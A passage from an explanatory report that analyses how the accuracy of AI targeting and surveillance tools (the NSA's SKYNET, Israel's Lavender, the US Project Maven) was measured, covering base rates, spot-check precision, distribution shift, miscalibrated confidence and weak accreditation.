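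The first score improved when the analysts added the numbers from the reports, but a second score on the same seven couriers got worse. For the second score, the analysts divided 1 by each held-out courier's place in the ranking and averaged the results, so a higher figure is better. The average fell from 1/9.9 to 1/14. With seven couriers, one slipping from second place to fourth would be enough to cause that drop. The extra data may have improved the forest's ranking of typical couriers and worsened it at the very top of the list, or the difference may be noise.

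### Random phones as examples of innocent people

The NSA assumed that the random phones did not belong to couriers. This is reasonable because even if Pakistan had 1,000 courier phones, a sample of 100,000 would contain about two. A random sample is also the right kind for estimating how many phones the detector will flag across the country.

A random sample is a poor test of whether the detector can recognise a courier, though. Most people rarely travel between cities, so a program could tell them from couriers by detecting frequent travel. The hard cases are people who travel like couriers for other reasons, such as lorry drivers, traders and reporters, and the sample contains few of them.

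In an invented example, one phone in 10,000 belongs to a long-distance lorry driver, and the detector flags 60 per cent of these drivers' phones but only 50 per cent of couriers' phones. A test on 100,000 random phones would include about ten drivers and wrongly flag six of them, a very low false-alarm rate of 0.006 per cent. Across 55 million phones, the detector would wrongly flag 3,300 drivers.

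The NSA's results depended on the comparison group. In initial experiments, the averaging detector had an equal error rate of 10 to 20 per cent, which is the miss rate and the false-alarm rate at the threshold where the two are equal. According to the slides that The Intercept published, it performed "much worse" when the analysts limited the comparison to phones seen in Pakistan and nowhere else except possibly Afghanistan, and excluded those of the United States and its closest intelligence allies. A stricter test would have matched each courier with people who travelled equally often on the same roads.

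### From a rate to a number of people

Precision depends on how many couriers there were, which nobody knows. Suppose first that 100 of the 55 million phones belonged to couriers. At the lower false-alarm rate the calculation is

false alarms = 0.00008 × 55,000,000 = 4,400

couriers flagged = 0.5 × 100 = 50

precision = 50 / (50 + 4,400) = 1.1 per cent

The table repeats this for the higher false-alarm rate and for 1,000 courier phones. The last column shows how many courier phones a team could expect to find by checking 500 flagged phones at random.

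| Courier phones (assumed) | False-alarm rate | False alarms | Couriers flagged | Precision | Couriers found in 500 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.18% | 99,000 | 50 | 0.05% | 0.25 |
| 100 | 0.008% | 4,400 | 50 | 1.1% | 5.6 |
| 1,000 | 0.18% | 99,000 | 500 | 0.5% | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.008% | 4,400 | 500 | 10.2% | 51 |

Nextgov's estimate that SKYNET could have mislabelled about 99,000 people uses the higher rate. The NSA's better detector, shown at the end of the same presentation, would still have been wrong about roughly 90 per cent of the phones it flagged if there were 1,000 courier phones, and about 99 per cent if there were 100. The miss rate is also uncertain. If it were between 10 and 90 per cent and there were 100 courier phones, between 0.2 and 2 per cent of the flagged phones could belong to couriers.

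The security writer Bruce Schneier has often used this arithmetic against programs that look for terrorists. His *Criminal Intent Prescreening and the Base Rate Fallacy* (2012) argues that tests for such rare events are useless because false positives far outnumber true positives. That is right if the police arrest everyone a program flags, but too strong if the program only suggests where to look. If there are 100 courier phones, a random phone has a one in 550,000 chance of being a courier's, while a phone flagged by the better detector has about a one in 89 chance.

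### A journalist near the top of the list

The analysts also ran the forest on all 55 million phones. The highest-scoring phone among those that had travelled to both Peshawar and Lahore probably belonged to Ahmad Muaffaq Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad. The slide about him gave a terrorist watch-list number and labelled him a member of al-Qaeda, but it also recorded that he worked for Al Jazeera. The Intercept (2015) notes that he had reported on the Taliban and al-Qaeda throughout his career and had interviewed Osama bin Laden.

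Zaidan denies joining any terrorist group. When The Intercept (2015) asked him about the surveillance, he called the monitoring of journalists "absolutely immoral and unethical". His work as a journalist could explain why he travelled like a courier, and a detector that uses only phone behaviour cannot directly distinguish a journalist from a courier.

The blog emptywheel argues that the United States was already targeting Zaidan and that SKYNET only identified him again. That makes his high score hard to classify, because an analyst who trusted the watch list would call it a success, while one who believed Zaidan was only a reporter would call it a false alarm.

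The NSA's main check on the nationwide run had the same problem. The agency counted how many of the highest-scoring phones were "tasked", meaning it was already collecting their communications. The better forest had 21 tasked phones in its top 500 and six in its top 100, where random choice would have produced 0.64 and 0.13 on average. Luck cannot explain these results, but it could explain the earlier forest's "7x improvement" in the top 100, which came from a single tasked phone. A random list of 100 would contain at least one about 12 per cent of the time.

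But the NSA can task a phone for many reasons, so the count measures agreement with its existing suspicions. Any training phones that were tasked and remained in the ranking would also have raised the count. The analysts took the 21 tasked phones as a sign that they were "on the right track", though their conclusions called the result only "hopefully indicative" of good performance in real use. The other 479 phones in the top 500 could have belonged to undiscovered couriers or to more people like Zaidan, and the ranking could not distinguish between them.

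### Leads and targets

No slide shows that the United States captured or killed anyone because of a SKYNET score alone. The American Civil Liberties Union's *SKYNET* (2015), which summarizes the NSA's other presentation, describes a process in which data collection and automated analysis lead to "analytic triage". Human analysts therefore had a role between the score and any later action, although this does not establish how well they reviewed the scores. Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones* also points to Martin Robbins's rebuttal, in the *Guardian*, of press accounts that linked the program to drone strikes.

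Zaidan later sued the US government, claiming it had put him on a list of people to kill. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. District Court Holds U.S. Citizen Can Challenge His Inclusion* explains that to avoid dismissal he had to show standing, meaning that he was entitled to bring the case. The government argued that he had failed to allege a link between SKYNET and the list, and Courthouse News reports that the judge, Rosemary Collyer, agreed. Her ruling concerned his allegations, so it does not settle whether such a link existed.

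If SKYNET only supplied leads, its value depended on how many of them analysts could check. The model of information prioritisation that Ish and colleagues built at RAND fits this situation. In it, the analyst checks flagged items first, picking among them at random. Let M be the number she can check and F the number the tool flags. While M is smaller than F,

useful items found = precision × M

Once she has checked all the flagged items, further checks will find useful items only at the rate they occur among the unflagged ones.

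In their example, 10,000 images arrive each day, ten of them are useful, and the analyst can look at 100. Without help, she finds one useful image every ten days. With a tool that has 62 per cent recall and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the useless images, she finds three useful images a day, even though the tool's precision is only 3 per cent. A second tool wrongly flags only 1 per cent of the useless images, which makes it more accurate overall, at 99 per cent against 98. But its recall is 10 per cent, and she finds only one useful image a day.

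The last column of the table gives the model's figures for SKYNET with 100 courier phones. In 500 checks, a team using the better detector would expect to find between five and six courier phones. With the earlier detector, it would need about 2,000 checks to find one. After checking all 4,450 phones flagged by the better detector, the team would have found 50 courier phones and would need about 1.1 million more checks to expect another.

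Ish and colleagues also use the model to show that, under fairly mild assumptions, the threshold should be set so that the tool flags exactly as many items as the analyst can check. If it flags more, she spends time on weaker leads, and if it flags fewer, she has to choose the rest without its help. A team with time for 500 checks should therefore use only the top 500 phones, as the NSA did in one of its counts.

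The NSA's test could not measure performance at that threshold. Flagging 500 phones out of 55 million corresponds to about one phone in a test sample of 100,000, which is too few to estimate a false-alarm rate. Seven known couriers are also too few to estimate what share of real couriers would score above the threshold. To test the threshold analysts would use, the NSA needed millions of random phones and many more known couriers. It had enough phones but probably not enough known couriers.

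The RAND model counts a false alarm only as lost analyst time. At 1.1 per cent precision, the team makes 89 checks for each courier phone it finds. That is worthwhile if a check takes an hour with existing files and the courier might lead to al-Qaeda's leaders. If each check means months of surveillance, 88 other phone users also lose their privacy, and the model doesn't include that harm. The model also assumes that nobody is trying to defeat the tool. A courier who learned what the NSA was looking for could keep one SIM, leave his phone on and make some ordinary calls.

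The NSA could have measured precision directly, without any more known couriers, by picking 60 of the top 500 phones at random and investigating their users by other means. If it had found none who were couriers, precision was probably below 5 per cent, by the 3/n rule. The investigators would have had to work without knowing that the phones came from SKYNET's list, since a high score could itself have persuaded them that a traveller was a courier.

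## Lavender: an accuracy figure taken from a spot check

The most direct way to measure a detector's precision is to investigate a random sample of the people it flags. The NSA's slides on SKYNET record no such check. The Israeli army reportedly did one in October 2023 on Lavender, a system that rated people in Gaza for links to armed groups. It then reportedly relied on the result to bomb people on Lavender's list with little further checking.

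### The report and the army's denial

The account comes from *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian publication, and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call. Yuval Abraham interviewed six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and had first-hand experience of AI targeting tools. They told him that Lavender marked suspected members of the military wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, including junior ones, and marked as many as 37,000 people in the first weeks of the war.

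*‘Lavender’* (2024), archived by the AI Incident Database, reports that the software learned the characteristics of known operatives and then scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had selected, and judged that 90 per cent of them were affiliated with Hamas. Until then, officers had used Lavender's lists only as an aid. Afterwards, the sources said, the army let them adopt the lists without examining the intelligence behind each name.

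The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) disputes this account. In a reply that the AI Incident Database reproduces as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), it described Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence on members of armed groups. It denied using any AI system that identifies terrorists or tries to predict whether a person is one. It said the database was not a list of people eligible for attack, and that IDF directives require analysts to verify every target independently. The IDF does not mention the sample or the 90 per cent figure in its reply.

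Some evidence supports Abraham's description of the software. He obtained footage of a 2023 lecture by the head of the data science and AI centre in Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit. The officer described a tool that found "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants, though Abraham does not quote him naming Lavender. The NZ Herald also describes Lavender as a machine-learning tool that predicts how likely a Palestinian is to belong to a militant group, but neither source confirms the spot check.

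No government or court appears to have published an audit of Lavender. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence research institute RUSI, concludes that outsiders cannot fully judge the reported claims unless the IDF opens its systems to them. Later work relies heavily on the same journalism. Woodcock and Rehak's legal and technical study of Lavender, discussed in their *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), draws particularly on Abraham's reporting. Abraham also co-directed *NAZA*, a 2026 documentary with 24 anonymous interviewees. The Times of Israel objects in *NAZA’s claims about IDF conduct in Gaza are grave* that the interviewees cover different subjects and that the film does not independently verify what they say.

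The army's investigations of particular incidents have not filled the gap either. BBC Verify, the broadcaster's fact-checking unit, identified 300 incidents since October 2023 that the army said it was investigating, and found that the army had published results for only 28. The figures appear in a Turkish reprint, *BBC Verify, İsrail ordusunun 254 olay soruşturmasını kamuoyuna açmadığını tespit etti*, and do not concern Lavender specifically.

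### What the sample could measure

If the army ran the check as Abraham's sources describe, the 90 per cent figure estimates precision, because staff drew the sample from people Lavender had already marked. This is a sensible design because, unlike with SKYNET, nobody has to guess the base rate.

"Several hundred" is vague, but the exact number matters little. Suppose the staff checked 300 people and judged 270 of them to be correct. The usual approximation for the margin of error at 95 per cent confidence is

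1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / 300) = 0.034

or 3.4 percentage points. A slightly better method gives a range from about 86 to 93 per cent. With 900 people, the range would be about 88 to 92 per cent.

A 10 per cent error rate on a list of 37,000 would mean 3,700 people wrongly marked, and the range for 300 checks would mean roughly 2,600 to 5,200. These numbers are estimated from the reported figures; nobody counted the errors on the full list. They also assume that the staff drew their sample from that list. A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said that 37,000 was the system's peak and that the number changed all the time, so the sample may have come from a shorter list with a different error rate.

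The check also could not measure recall, the share of all militants whom Lavender had marked, because it included nobody left unmarked. To estimate recall, the staff would have needed a second sample, from the unmarked population. Gaza had about 2.3 million residents, so about 2.26 million would have been unmarked when the list was at its longest. If the staff had investigated 300 of these at random and found no militants, then by the 3/n rule up to 1 per cent of the unmarked population, or about 22,600 people, could still have been militants. With 33,300 militants correctly marked, recall could then be anywhere from about 60 to 100 per cent.

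Precision also does not measure the harm from the strikes. Two of Abraham's sources said the army in the first weeks permitted the killing of up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior operative. The IDF said it assesses each strike individually and does not attack when the expected harm to civilians is excessive. Whichever account is right, a perfectly accurate list would not protect the family of a man the army bombs at home. Ben Daniel (2026) argues in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* that better accuracy in each strike can encourage an army to carry out many more strikes.

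### Lower thresholds

B. said officers were under constant pressure to produce more targets, and attacked at a lower threshold on days when they didn't have enough. Woodcock and Rehak repeat the claim that the army adjusted the threshold to the weapons it had.

In an invented example, the army samples a list of 20,000 people, finds that 90 per cent are militants, and then lowers the score threshold to add 17,000 more. If the scores carry any information, the people added are less likely to be militants than those already on the list.

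| | People marked | Militants | Others | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original list | 20,000 | 18,000 | 2,000 | 90% |
| Added by the lower threshold | 17,000 | 10,200 | 6,800 | 60% |
| Whole list | 37,000 | 28,200 | 8,800 | 76% |

An army that kept quoting 90 per cent would expect 3,700 errors on the longer list, but there would be 8,800. Even 76 per cent would be too high for officers who had already struck everyone on the original list, because all their new targets would come from the group with 60 per cent precision.

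Staff could remedy this with less work than the original check took by drawing a new sample each time the threshold changed, only from the newly added people. They could also have divided the first sample into bands by score to see how quickly precision fell as scores dropped, though 300 people spread over ten bands would leave only 30 in each.

### Who counted as a member

The staff reportedly checked whether people were affiliated with Hamas. Elsewhere in the article, Abraham treats the 10 per cent of errors as people who did not belong to Hamas's military wing. The two criteria can give very different results, because Hamas also ran Gaza's government, including the police and civil defence. If 60 of the 270 people judged correct worked in those services, precision would be 90 per cent for affiliation and 70 per cent for membership of the military wing.

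In its reply, the IDF said that a person is a lawful target if he belongs to an organised armed group, such as Hamas's military wing, or directly takes part in hostilities. A test of whether Lavender found lawful targets would have to score its outputs against those conditions.

The definition of a Hamas operative may also have changed after the check. B. said the army sometimes used a broader definition, and Lavender then flagged police and civil defence workers. Another source, who had worked with the team that trained the system, said its training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry whom he did not consider militants. If the staff who checked the sample used the same broad definition, they would have marked these errors as correct.

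Testimony that four soldiers gave to the Israeli newspaper *Haaretz* in 2026 suggests that human analysts also applied loose standards. One of them, quoted in Common Dreams' *IDF Vets*, said that reservists in the targeting directorate, some with no intelligence background, marked as a target anyone who displayed Hamas symbols on Facebook or identified himself as Hamas. Whether people like them checked the Lavender sample is unknown.

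### Checkers with the same evidence

In October 2023 Israel had little independent knowledge of junior operatives to check Lavender's list against. B. told Abraham that the army had not routinely tracked them, and the *Haaretz* soldiers described the same gap. According to Arab 48's *سياسة النيران الإسرائيلية في حرب غزة* (2026), an Arabic account of the soldiers' testimony, military intelligence recommended that staff stop following anyone below the rank of brigade commander about a year before the war.

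The published accounts do not describe what the checkers consulted. They may have had captured documents or informants, but if they mainly read the intercepted communications that Lavender had processed, they would have repeated some of its mistakes. B. said that most of its errors arose when a Hamas member gave his phone to a son, an older brother or another man. A checker reading that phone's history would see months of calls to militants and would confirm the match, even though someone else now carries the phone.

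If this had happened in 30 of the 270 cases judged correct, the true precision would be 80 per cent. Checking all 37,000 names in the same way would not reveal these errors. Staff would need evidence from outside the phone records, such as a recent sighting of the person using the phone or a captured membership list.

The war also changed the behaviour that the software measured. A 2021 book that Abraham attributes to the commander of Unit 8200 recommends that a targeting system treat frequent changes of phone and address as signs of militancy, though the book does not name Lavender. *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026) points out that displaced civilians also change phones and addresses. If Lavender used such features, its precision could have fallen week by week with no change to the software, the threshold or the definition.

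### Why a human signature may add nothing

The IDF's main answer to criticism of Lavender is that people make the decisions. It repeated this after *NAZA* appeared, telling reporters that "human personnel only" selected and approved strikes, according to The Times of Israel's *IDF rejects testimonies in Israeli-made documentary about AI-powered killing in Gaza*. Ben Kimon's *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film* (2026) reports that the military again denied letting AI select targets.

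Abraham's sources agree that a person approved each target but dispute how much that person examined. B. said that he spent about 20 seconds on each target, did dozens a day, and checked only that the target was a man, often from his voice. The army assumed that a woman on the list was a mistake because the armed wings had no women in their ranks. This practice could have coexisted with the IDF's written requirement of independent verification, so the directive alone cannot show how closely targets were checked.

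Suppose Lavender marks 1,000 people and is wrong about 100, of whom 20 are women. The voice check removes the 20 women and passes the 80 men, so precision rises from 90 per cent to about 92 per cent (900 out of 980). The check would catch a phone a militant had given his wife but miss one he had given his son.

The rejection rate limits how many errors reviewers can catch. If 10 per cent of the names are wrong and reviewers reject 1 per cent of all names, they catch at most one error in ten, even if every rejection is right. An agency cannot tell from approval records whether a very low rejection rate means that the program is nearly always right or that the review is careless, so it cannot cite its officers' agreement with the program as further evidence of its accuracy.

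Whether a human check is a formality or a second validation depends largely on how long it takes. At 20 seconds each, one officer could get through 37,000 names in about 206 hours. At an hour each, the work would take 100 analysts more than six weeks of eight-hour days. One of Abraham's sources defended the shorter check, saying that in war a junior militant was not worth an officer's time. B. said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. He may be right that grieving soldiers make worse judgments, but to find out, the army would have had to give analysts and Lavender the same cases and compare their errors, which the reported spot check did not do.

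Woodcock warns of automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine's output too much and stop checking it. That is a plausible risk here, but the officers' accounts do not measure it. If B. is right, he approved names quickly because the protocol required little more, and training him to be sceptical would not have given him more time or better evidence.

B. also said that officers checked more carefully at first and stopped once they saw that Lavender was usually right. If continued, those early checks would have produced a running estimate of its error rate, without additional testing, as the threshold, the definition and the population's behaviour changed. By cutting them back to a voice check, the army would have lost its best chance of noticing that the 90 per cent figure no longer held.

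An army could test its reviewers by mixing into their daily work the files of, say, 100 people who investigators had already established were not militants. If the reviewers rejected 12 of these files, they would be catching about 12 per cent of such errors, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 6 to 20 per cent. Giving some reviewers 20 seconds and others an hour would show how much the extra time helped. Hiding Lavender's score from half of each group until they had made a judgment would show how much the score influenced their judgments.

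## Project Maven: image recognition away from its training data

Testers of image recognition can get better ground truth than anyone had for SKYNET or Lavender, because analysts usually agree on whether a clear photograph shows a tank, while they may disagree about whether a man belongs to an armed group. But a system that scores well on one set of photographs may do worse in another season, from another angle, or when a crew hides its tank. Figures from Project Maven, the US military's image-recognition programme, and from a smaller Air Force experiment suggest how far scores can fall.

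### From drone video to a targeting platform

The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017 to bring AI to its forces, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* from CSIS, a Washington research institute. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data-analysis company Palantir became the main contractor. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* reports that a week into the first combat trials, the algorithm could identify people, vehicles and types of building with about 80 per cent accuracy.

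"Maven" now refers both to a set of image-recognition models and to the Maven Smart System, which is Palantir's software. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) oversees the models' development, MeriTalk reports. The Maven Smart System puts satellite images, drone video, radar data and intercepted signals on one display and helps staff plan strikes. Testing the models does not test the whole system, because the system also draws on databases that people maintain by hand.

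By March 2026 every US combatant command used the Maven Smart System, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). That month Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg set a deadline for making it a programme of record, which gives it stable funding. DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) puts the deadline at the end of the fiscal year. NATO bought its own version in 2025, according to the Wikipedia entry *Project Maven*. US forces relied on the system to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons when the United States went to war with Iran in February 2026. Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) summarises statements in which senior officials acknowledged this.

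### How a detector learns and how testers score it

A classifier gives one label to a whole picture, while a detector also has to locate each object. To train a detector, people first draw a box around every vehicle or building of interest and label it. NGA's director, Frank Whitworth, announced a labelling contract with an expected ceiling of more than $700 million (Federal News Network, 2024).

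Developers cut the labelled images into tiles and feed them to a neural network, which outputs boxes, each with a class and a score. Training penalises missed objects, wrong classes and misplaced boxes.

The network can learn to use any visual pattern that lowers the training penalty. If most tanks in the training images stood on bare summer ground, it may rely on a dark shape against pale soil, or on the tracks behind the tank. Both cues work in a test on more summer images. Snow can cover the tracks and whiten the tank, and the network must then rely on whatever else it learned.

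Scoring a detector requires a rule for deciding when a proposed box counts as a hit. The usual measure is intersection over union:

IoU = area the two boxes share / total area they cover

Many tests count a detection as a hit only if its IoU is at least 0.5. At 30 centimetres per pixel, a tank fills a box of about 24 by 12 pixels. If the detector proposes a box of the same size but two pixels off both horizontally and vertically, the boxes share 220 pixels and together cover 356, so the IoU is 220/356, or 0.62, and the box counts as a hit. If it is four pixels off both ways, they share 160 and cover 416, and the IoU is 0.38. The tester records both a miss and a false alarm, although an analyst looking at the box would see the tank at once. The rule can be too strict for an analyst who wants to know where to look and too lenient for someone who wants coordinates for a missile.

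The choice of test images matters more than the choice of rule. If developers cut one satellite photograph of a tank park into 200 tiles and assign them at random to training and testing, the test tiles show the same type of tank on the same ground in the same light as the training tiles. The score then mostly measures how well the network has memorized that scene. A fairer test uses images from places and dates that are absent from the training data.

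### Sixty per cent for the system, 84 for soldiers

The best-known field figures for Maven come from a 2024 Bloomberg report. As The Kyiv Independent summarises it, soldiers could correctly identify a tank 84 per cent of the time, while Maven was closer to 60 per cent and fell to 30 per cent in snow. The human analysts worked with the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which had used Maven to support Ukraine. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) attributes the 60 per cent figure to the Defense Department's own data, so the organisation that uses Maven seems to have measured its accuracy.

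The published accounts omit most of the information needed to interpret these numbers, including the number of images, the kinds of sensor, the version of the software and whether soldiers and software were tested on the same images. If the snow figure came from 50 images, for example, 15 correct answers would be compatible with a true rate of about 18 to 45 per cent. That would still be a real drop from 60 per cent, but its size would be uncertain.

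It is also unclear what "correctly identify" means. It most likely refers to recall, the share of tanks present that the system found, in which case it missed four in ten. It could also mean that the system correctly labelled 60 per cent of the objects that somebody had already located. Neither measure includes false alarms, so nobody can calculate how many empty fields an analyst would have to check. These uncertainties also mean that the fall from 80 per cent in the early trials to 60 per cent does not show that Maven got worse. The early trials covered people and buildings as well as vehicles, probably in much closer views.

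A detector that does worse than soldiers can still help them if it errs on different pictures. If 60 and 84 per cent are recall, and the two miss tanks independently of each other, the share that at least one of them finds is

1 − (0.40 × 0.16) = 0.936

or about 94 per cent. If every tank the system finds is one the soldiers would have found anyway, the share stays at 84 per cent and the only gain is speed. The published figures cannot distinguish between these cases. Whoever ran the test could, simply by counting the tanks that the software found and the soldiers missed.

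Even an accurate average depends on the weather in the test. Suppose Maven finds 60 per cent of tanks on bare ground and 30 per cent in snow. If snow appears in a tenth of the images, the average is

0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 30 = 57 per cent

In a month when snow appears in seven images out of ten, the average score falls to 39 per cent even though the model has not changed. An agency can predict that drop if it knows the separate scores for images with and without snow, but not if it knows only the 57 per cent average.

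*Military Times* was still quoting the 60 per cent figure in March 2026, and no newer field measurement of Maven appears to be public. The current models may be much better.

### Later years and distant places

Maven's data are secret, so the effect is easier to study in public images. *WILDS* (Koh et al., 2021), a collection of tests for distribution shift, includes a set of satellite photographs called Functional Map of the World (FMoW). Each photograph is labelled with one of 62 uses of a building or piece of land, such as an airport. Koh and colleagues trained a network on images taken before 2013, then tested it on images of other places, first from the same years and then from 2016 onwards.

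| Test images | Accuracy, all regions | Accuracy, worst region |
|---|---|---|
| Same years as training | 59.7% | 58.3% |
| 2016 onwards | 53.0% | 32.3% |

The overall score fell by less than seven points, which many users would accept, but in Africa, the worst region, the network was right less than a third of the time. Even a tester who broke down the results by region would have found a gap of only 1.4 points if all the images came from the same years as the training data, and would have concluded that the network worked about equally well everywhere. The problem appeared only in later images of a poorly covered region. The training set had few African images, so the test on those years may have sampled only a narrow part of what the continent looks like from above.

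The task was to classify whole pictures, which is different from finding tanks, and a current model would probably score higher in every cell of the table. The numbers are therefore a poor guide to Maven's accuracy in 2026. They are more useful for designing tests, because testing date and region separately would not have revealed how badly the network did when both changed.

Testing every combination of conditions is impractical. Four seasons, three viewing angles, three sensors, five kinds of terrain and four times of day make 720 combinations. Testing each with 100 labelled objects, for a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way, would require 72,000 objects. Some combinations rarely occur, and for others an agency may have no pictures of the object. Testers have to choose which combinations to test, and it makes sense to start with the conditions officers expect in the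 next operation.

### High confidence from a new angle

An Air Force experiment suggests that users cannot count on a detector to report lower confidence in unfamiliar conditions, which would at least warn them. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, a 2021 article in Defense One, reports remarks on the experiment by Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence officer. The experimental program recognised a surface-to-surface missile well in perfect conditions, but its performance collapsed when the sensor and the viewing angle changed.

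Simpson put the program's accuracy at about 25 per cent, but he was more worried that it rated itself right 90 per cent of the time. Slashdot's *An Experimental Target-Recognition AI Mistakenly Thought It Was Succeeding* (2021) quotes him calling it "confidently wrong" and blaming the training data, not the algorithm. Simpson was describing a test, though Air Force Times later reported the 25 per cent as accuracy in real conditions. His published remarks don't give the number of images, and because the sensor and the angle changed together, nobody can tell from the remarks which change reduced accuracy more.

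The way many networks calculate confidence explains how this can happen. The network gives each possible class a raw score, z, and a formula called softmax turns the raw scores into shares that add up to 1:

confidence in class i = e^(z_i) / (sum of e^(z_j) over all classes j)

An image-recognition network might be able to label a picture only as a missile, a lorry or a building. For a familiar picture of a missile, the raw scores might be 4, 1 and 1. Since e^4 is 54.6 and e^1 is 2.7, the confidence in "missile" is 54.6 / 60.0, or 91 per cent. A strange picture that matches none of the labels well might score −6, −9 and −9, but the confidence in "missile" would still be 91 per cent, because the formula depends only on the differences between the scores. The formula divides the full 100 per cent among the available labels, which do not include "none of these" unless the developers add it.

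During training, developers can adjust a model's confidence scores so that answers with 90 per cent confidence are right 90 per cent of the time. This is called calibration, and it holds only for pictures like those used in the adjustment. An analyst who receives 1,000 detections at 90 per cent confidence expects 100 mistakes, but she gets 750 if the tool behaves like Simpson's program. Raising the threshold may not help much, because many of the wrong answers also have high scores.

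A very small test would expose a gap this large. Suppose the Air Force had labelled ten pictures of missiles from the new sensor. A program that is right 90 per cent of the time would get five or fewer right in about one in 600 such tests, while one that is right 25 per cent of the time would do so in about 98 per cent of them. Ten pictures are therefore enough to find out that a model should not be trusted yet. Simpson is right that better training data would have helped, but collecting enough pictures to retrain a model can take months.

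### Weather and opponents

An opponent can place camouflage nets where they will most impair a detector, whereas snow falls independently of the detector's weaknesses. Testers need to separate these two problems because the same test results support different conclusions about each.

Consider a detector with the following invented results.

| Condition | Recall | Share of tanks before the war |
|---|---|---|
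| In the open | 85% | 70% |
| Under trees | 60% | 25% |
| Under nets | 30% | 5% |

Weighting each result by its share gives an overall recall of 76 per cent, which is a fair forecast as long as the shares stay the same. Once an opponent learns that satellites are finding its tanks, it can put all of them under nets, and recall falls to 30 per cent. The weighted average is useful when conditions change naturally, but the useful figure against an opponent is the lowest recall under any condition it has the means to create, including conditions that nobody tested.

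Ihor Matviyuk, whose company Aero Center builds semi-autonomous drones for Ukraine, told Military Times that automatic targeting catches fewer than half of targets because "they are all still camouflaged". He knows the problem first-hand, but he gave no count, and his drones are a different system from Maven. The article presents the 60 per cent figure for Maven as support for his view. That figure does not separate hidden tanks from badly lit or distant ones, and snow is the only condition with a separate published result.

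Decoys cause a different failure from camouflage. Suppose an area contains 20 real tanks, and a detector finds 18 of them with no false alarms. The opponent then adds 60 inflatable tanks, and the detector flags 54 of those. Recall is still 90 per cent, but precision has fallen from 100 to 25 per cent (18 out of 72), so an army that fires one missile at each flagged object will waste three out of four. A test set of real tanks and empty fields would not measure this. Testers also need photographs of decoys, preferably of the type the opponent owns.

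Trials with nets and decoys can still establish specific weaknesses. If one make of net hides a tank from one version of the detector in 40 trials out of 50, developers have a real problem to work on. If the net never hides the tank, testers have learned only about that net. The opponent may next lay old tyres along the wings of a parked bomber to break up its outline, or paint the outline of a bomber on the tarmac beside it. After developers add such pictures to the training data, the opponent can change the pattern again, so testers have to repeat the trials whenever either side changes its methods.

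An opponent also needs to find out which ways of fooling the detector work. If he never learns which of his tanks it found, he has to guess, or practise on a commercial model and hope that the military one has the same weaknesses. A red team that sees the detector's score after every attempt has an easier task, so its success rate may overstate the danger.

### Accreditation of image models

In August 2024 Whitworth announced a pilot scheme called Accreditation of GEOINT AI Models (AGAIM), where GEOINT means intelligence from imagery and maps. According to DefenseScoop (2024), the scheme aims to create a new government standard for judging how robust and reliable image-recognition models are. Such a scheme could in principle require developers to report results for snow, steep angles and unfamiliar regions before a model reaches users.

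The scheme assesses less than its name suggests. According to NGA (2024), accreditation "evaluates the methodology and robustness of a program's model development and test procedures". A program that followed excellent procedures and honestly recorded that its model finds 30 per cent of tanks in snow would therefore deserve accreditation, even though the model would be no use in those conditions.

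Checking procedures is still worthwhile because it can reveal mistakes that inflate a score but can't be detected from the score alone. An assessor can find out whether tiles from one photograph ended up in both the training and test sets, whether the test images came from new places, and who supplied the labels. But the assessor would also need to run the model on sequestered images to check the reported accuracy. The published criteria do not set a minimum accuracy for any condition.

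The scheme is also not very independent. NGA runs the accreditation pilot, but it also oversees the development of Maven's models and supplies its own models to forces through Maven. When NGA appointed Mark Munsell chief AI officer, it made him responsible for coordinating the agency's AI work and for governance initiatives, including AGAIM. A model's examiners may be conscientious and have no part in building it, but they answer to the same official as its developers. The British accreditation proposal discussed earlier at least separated the accreditors from the organisation that wanted the tool.

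NGA does not appear to have published any results from the pilot, such as how many models it examined, how many failed or what the developers had to change. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether accreditation has ever kept a weak model out of use.

### The school at Minab

Official inquiries appear to have examined the role of AI in only one mistaken strike of 2025 or 2026, which took place during the war with Iran. On 28 February 2026, US missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The building had once been part of a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Military Times cites an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images, which found that a wall had separated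 the school from the compound by 2016.

The Pentagon had not released its report by mid-October 2026, so most of what is known about its inquiry comes from unnamed officials. They agree that the information about the site was out of date. Just Security summarises the preliminary finding as a targeting error caused by outdated coding at the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA). Investigators also considered whether AI models were to blame, but officials thought new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, according to Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*. Semafor's sources gave a similar account in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*.

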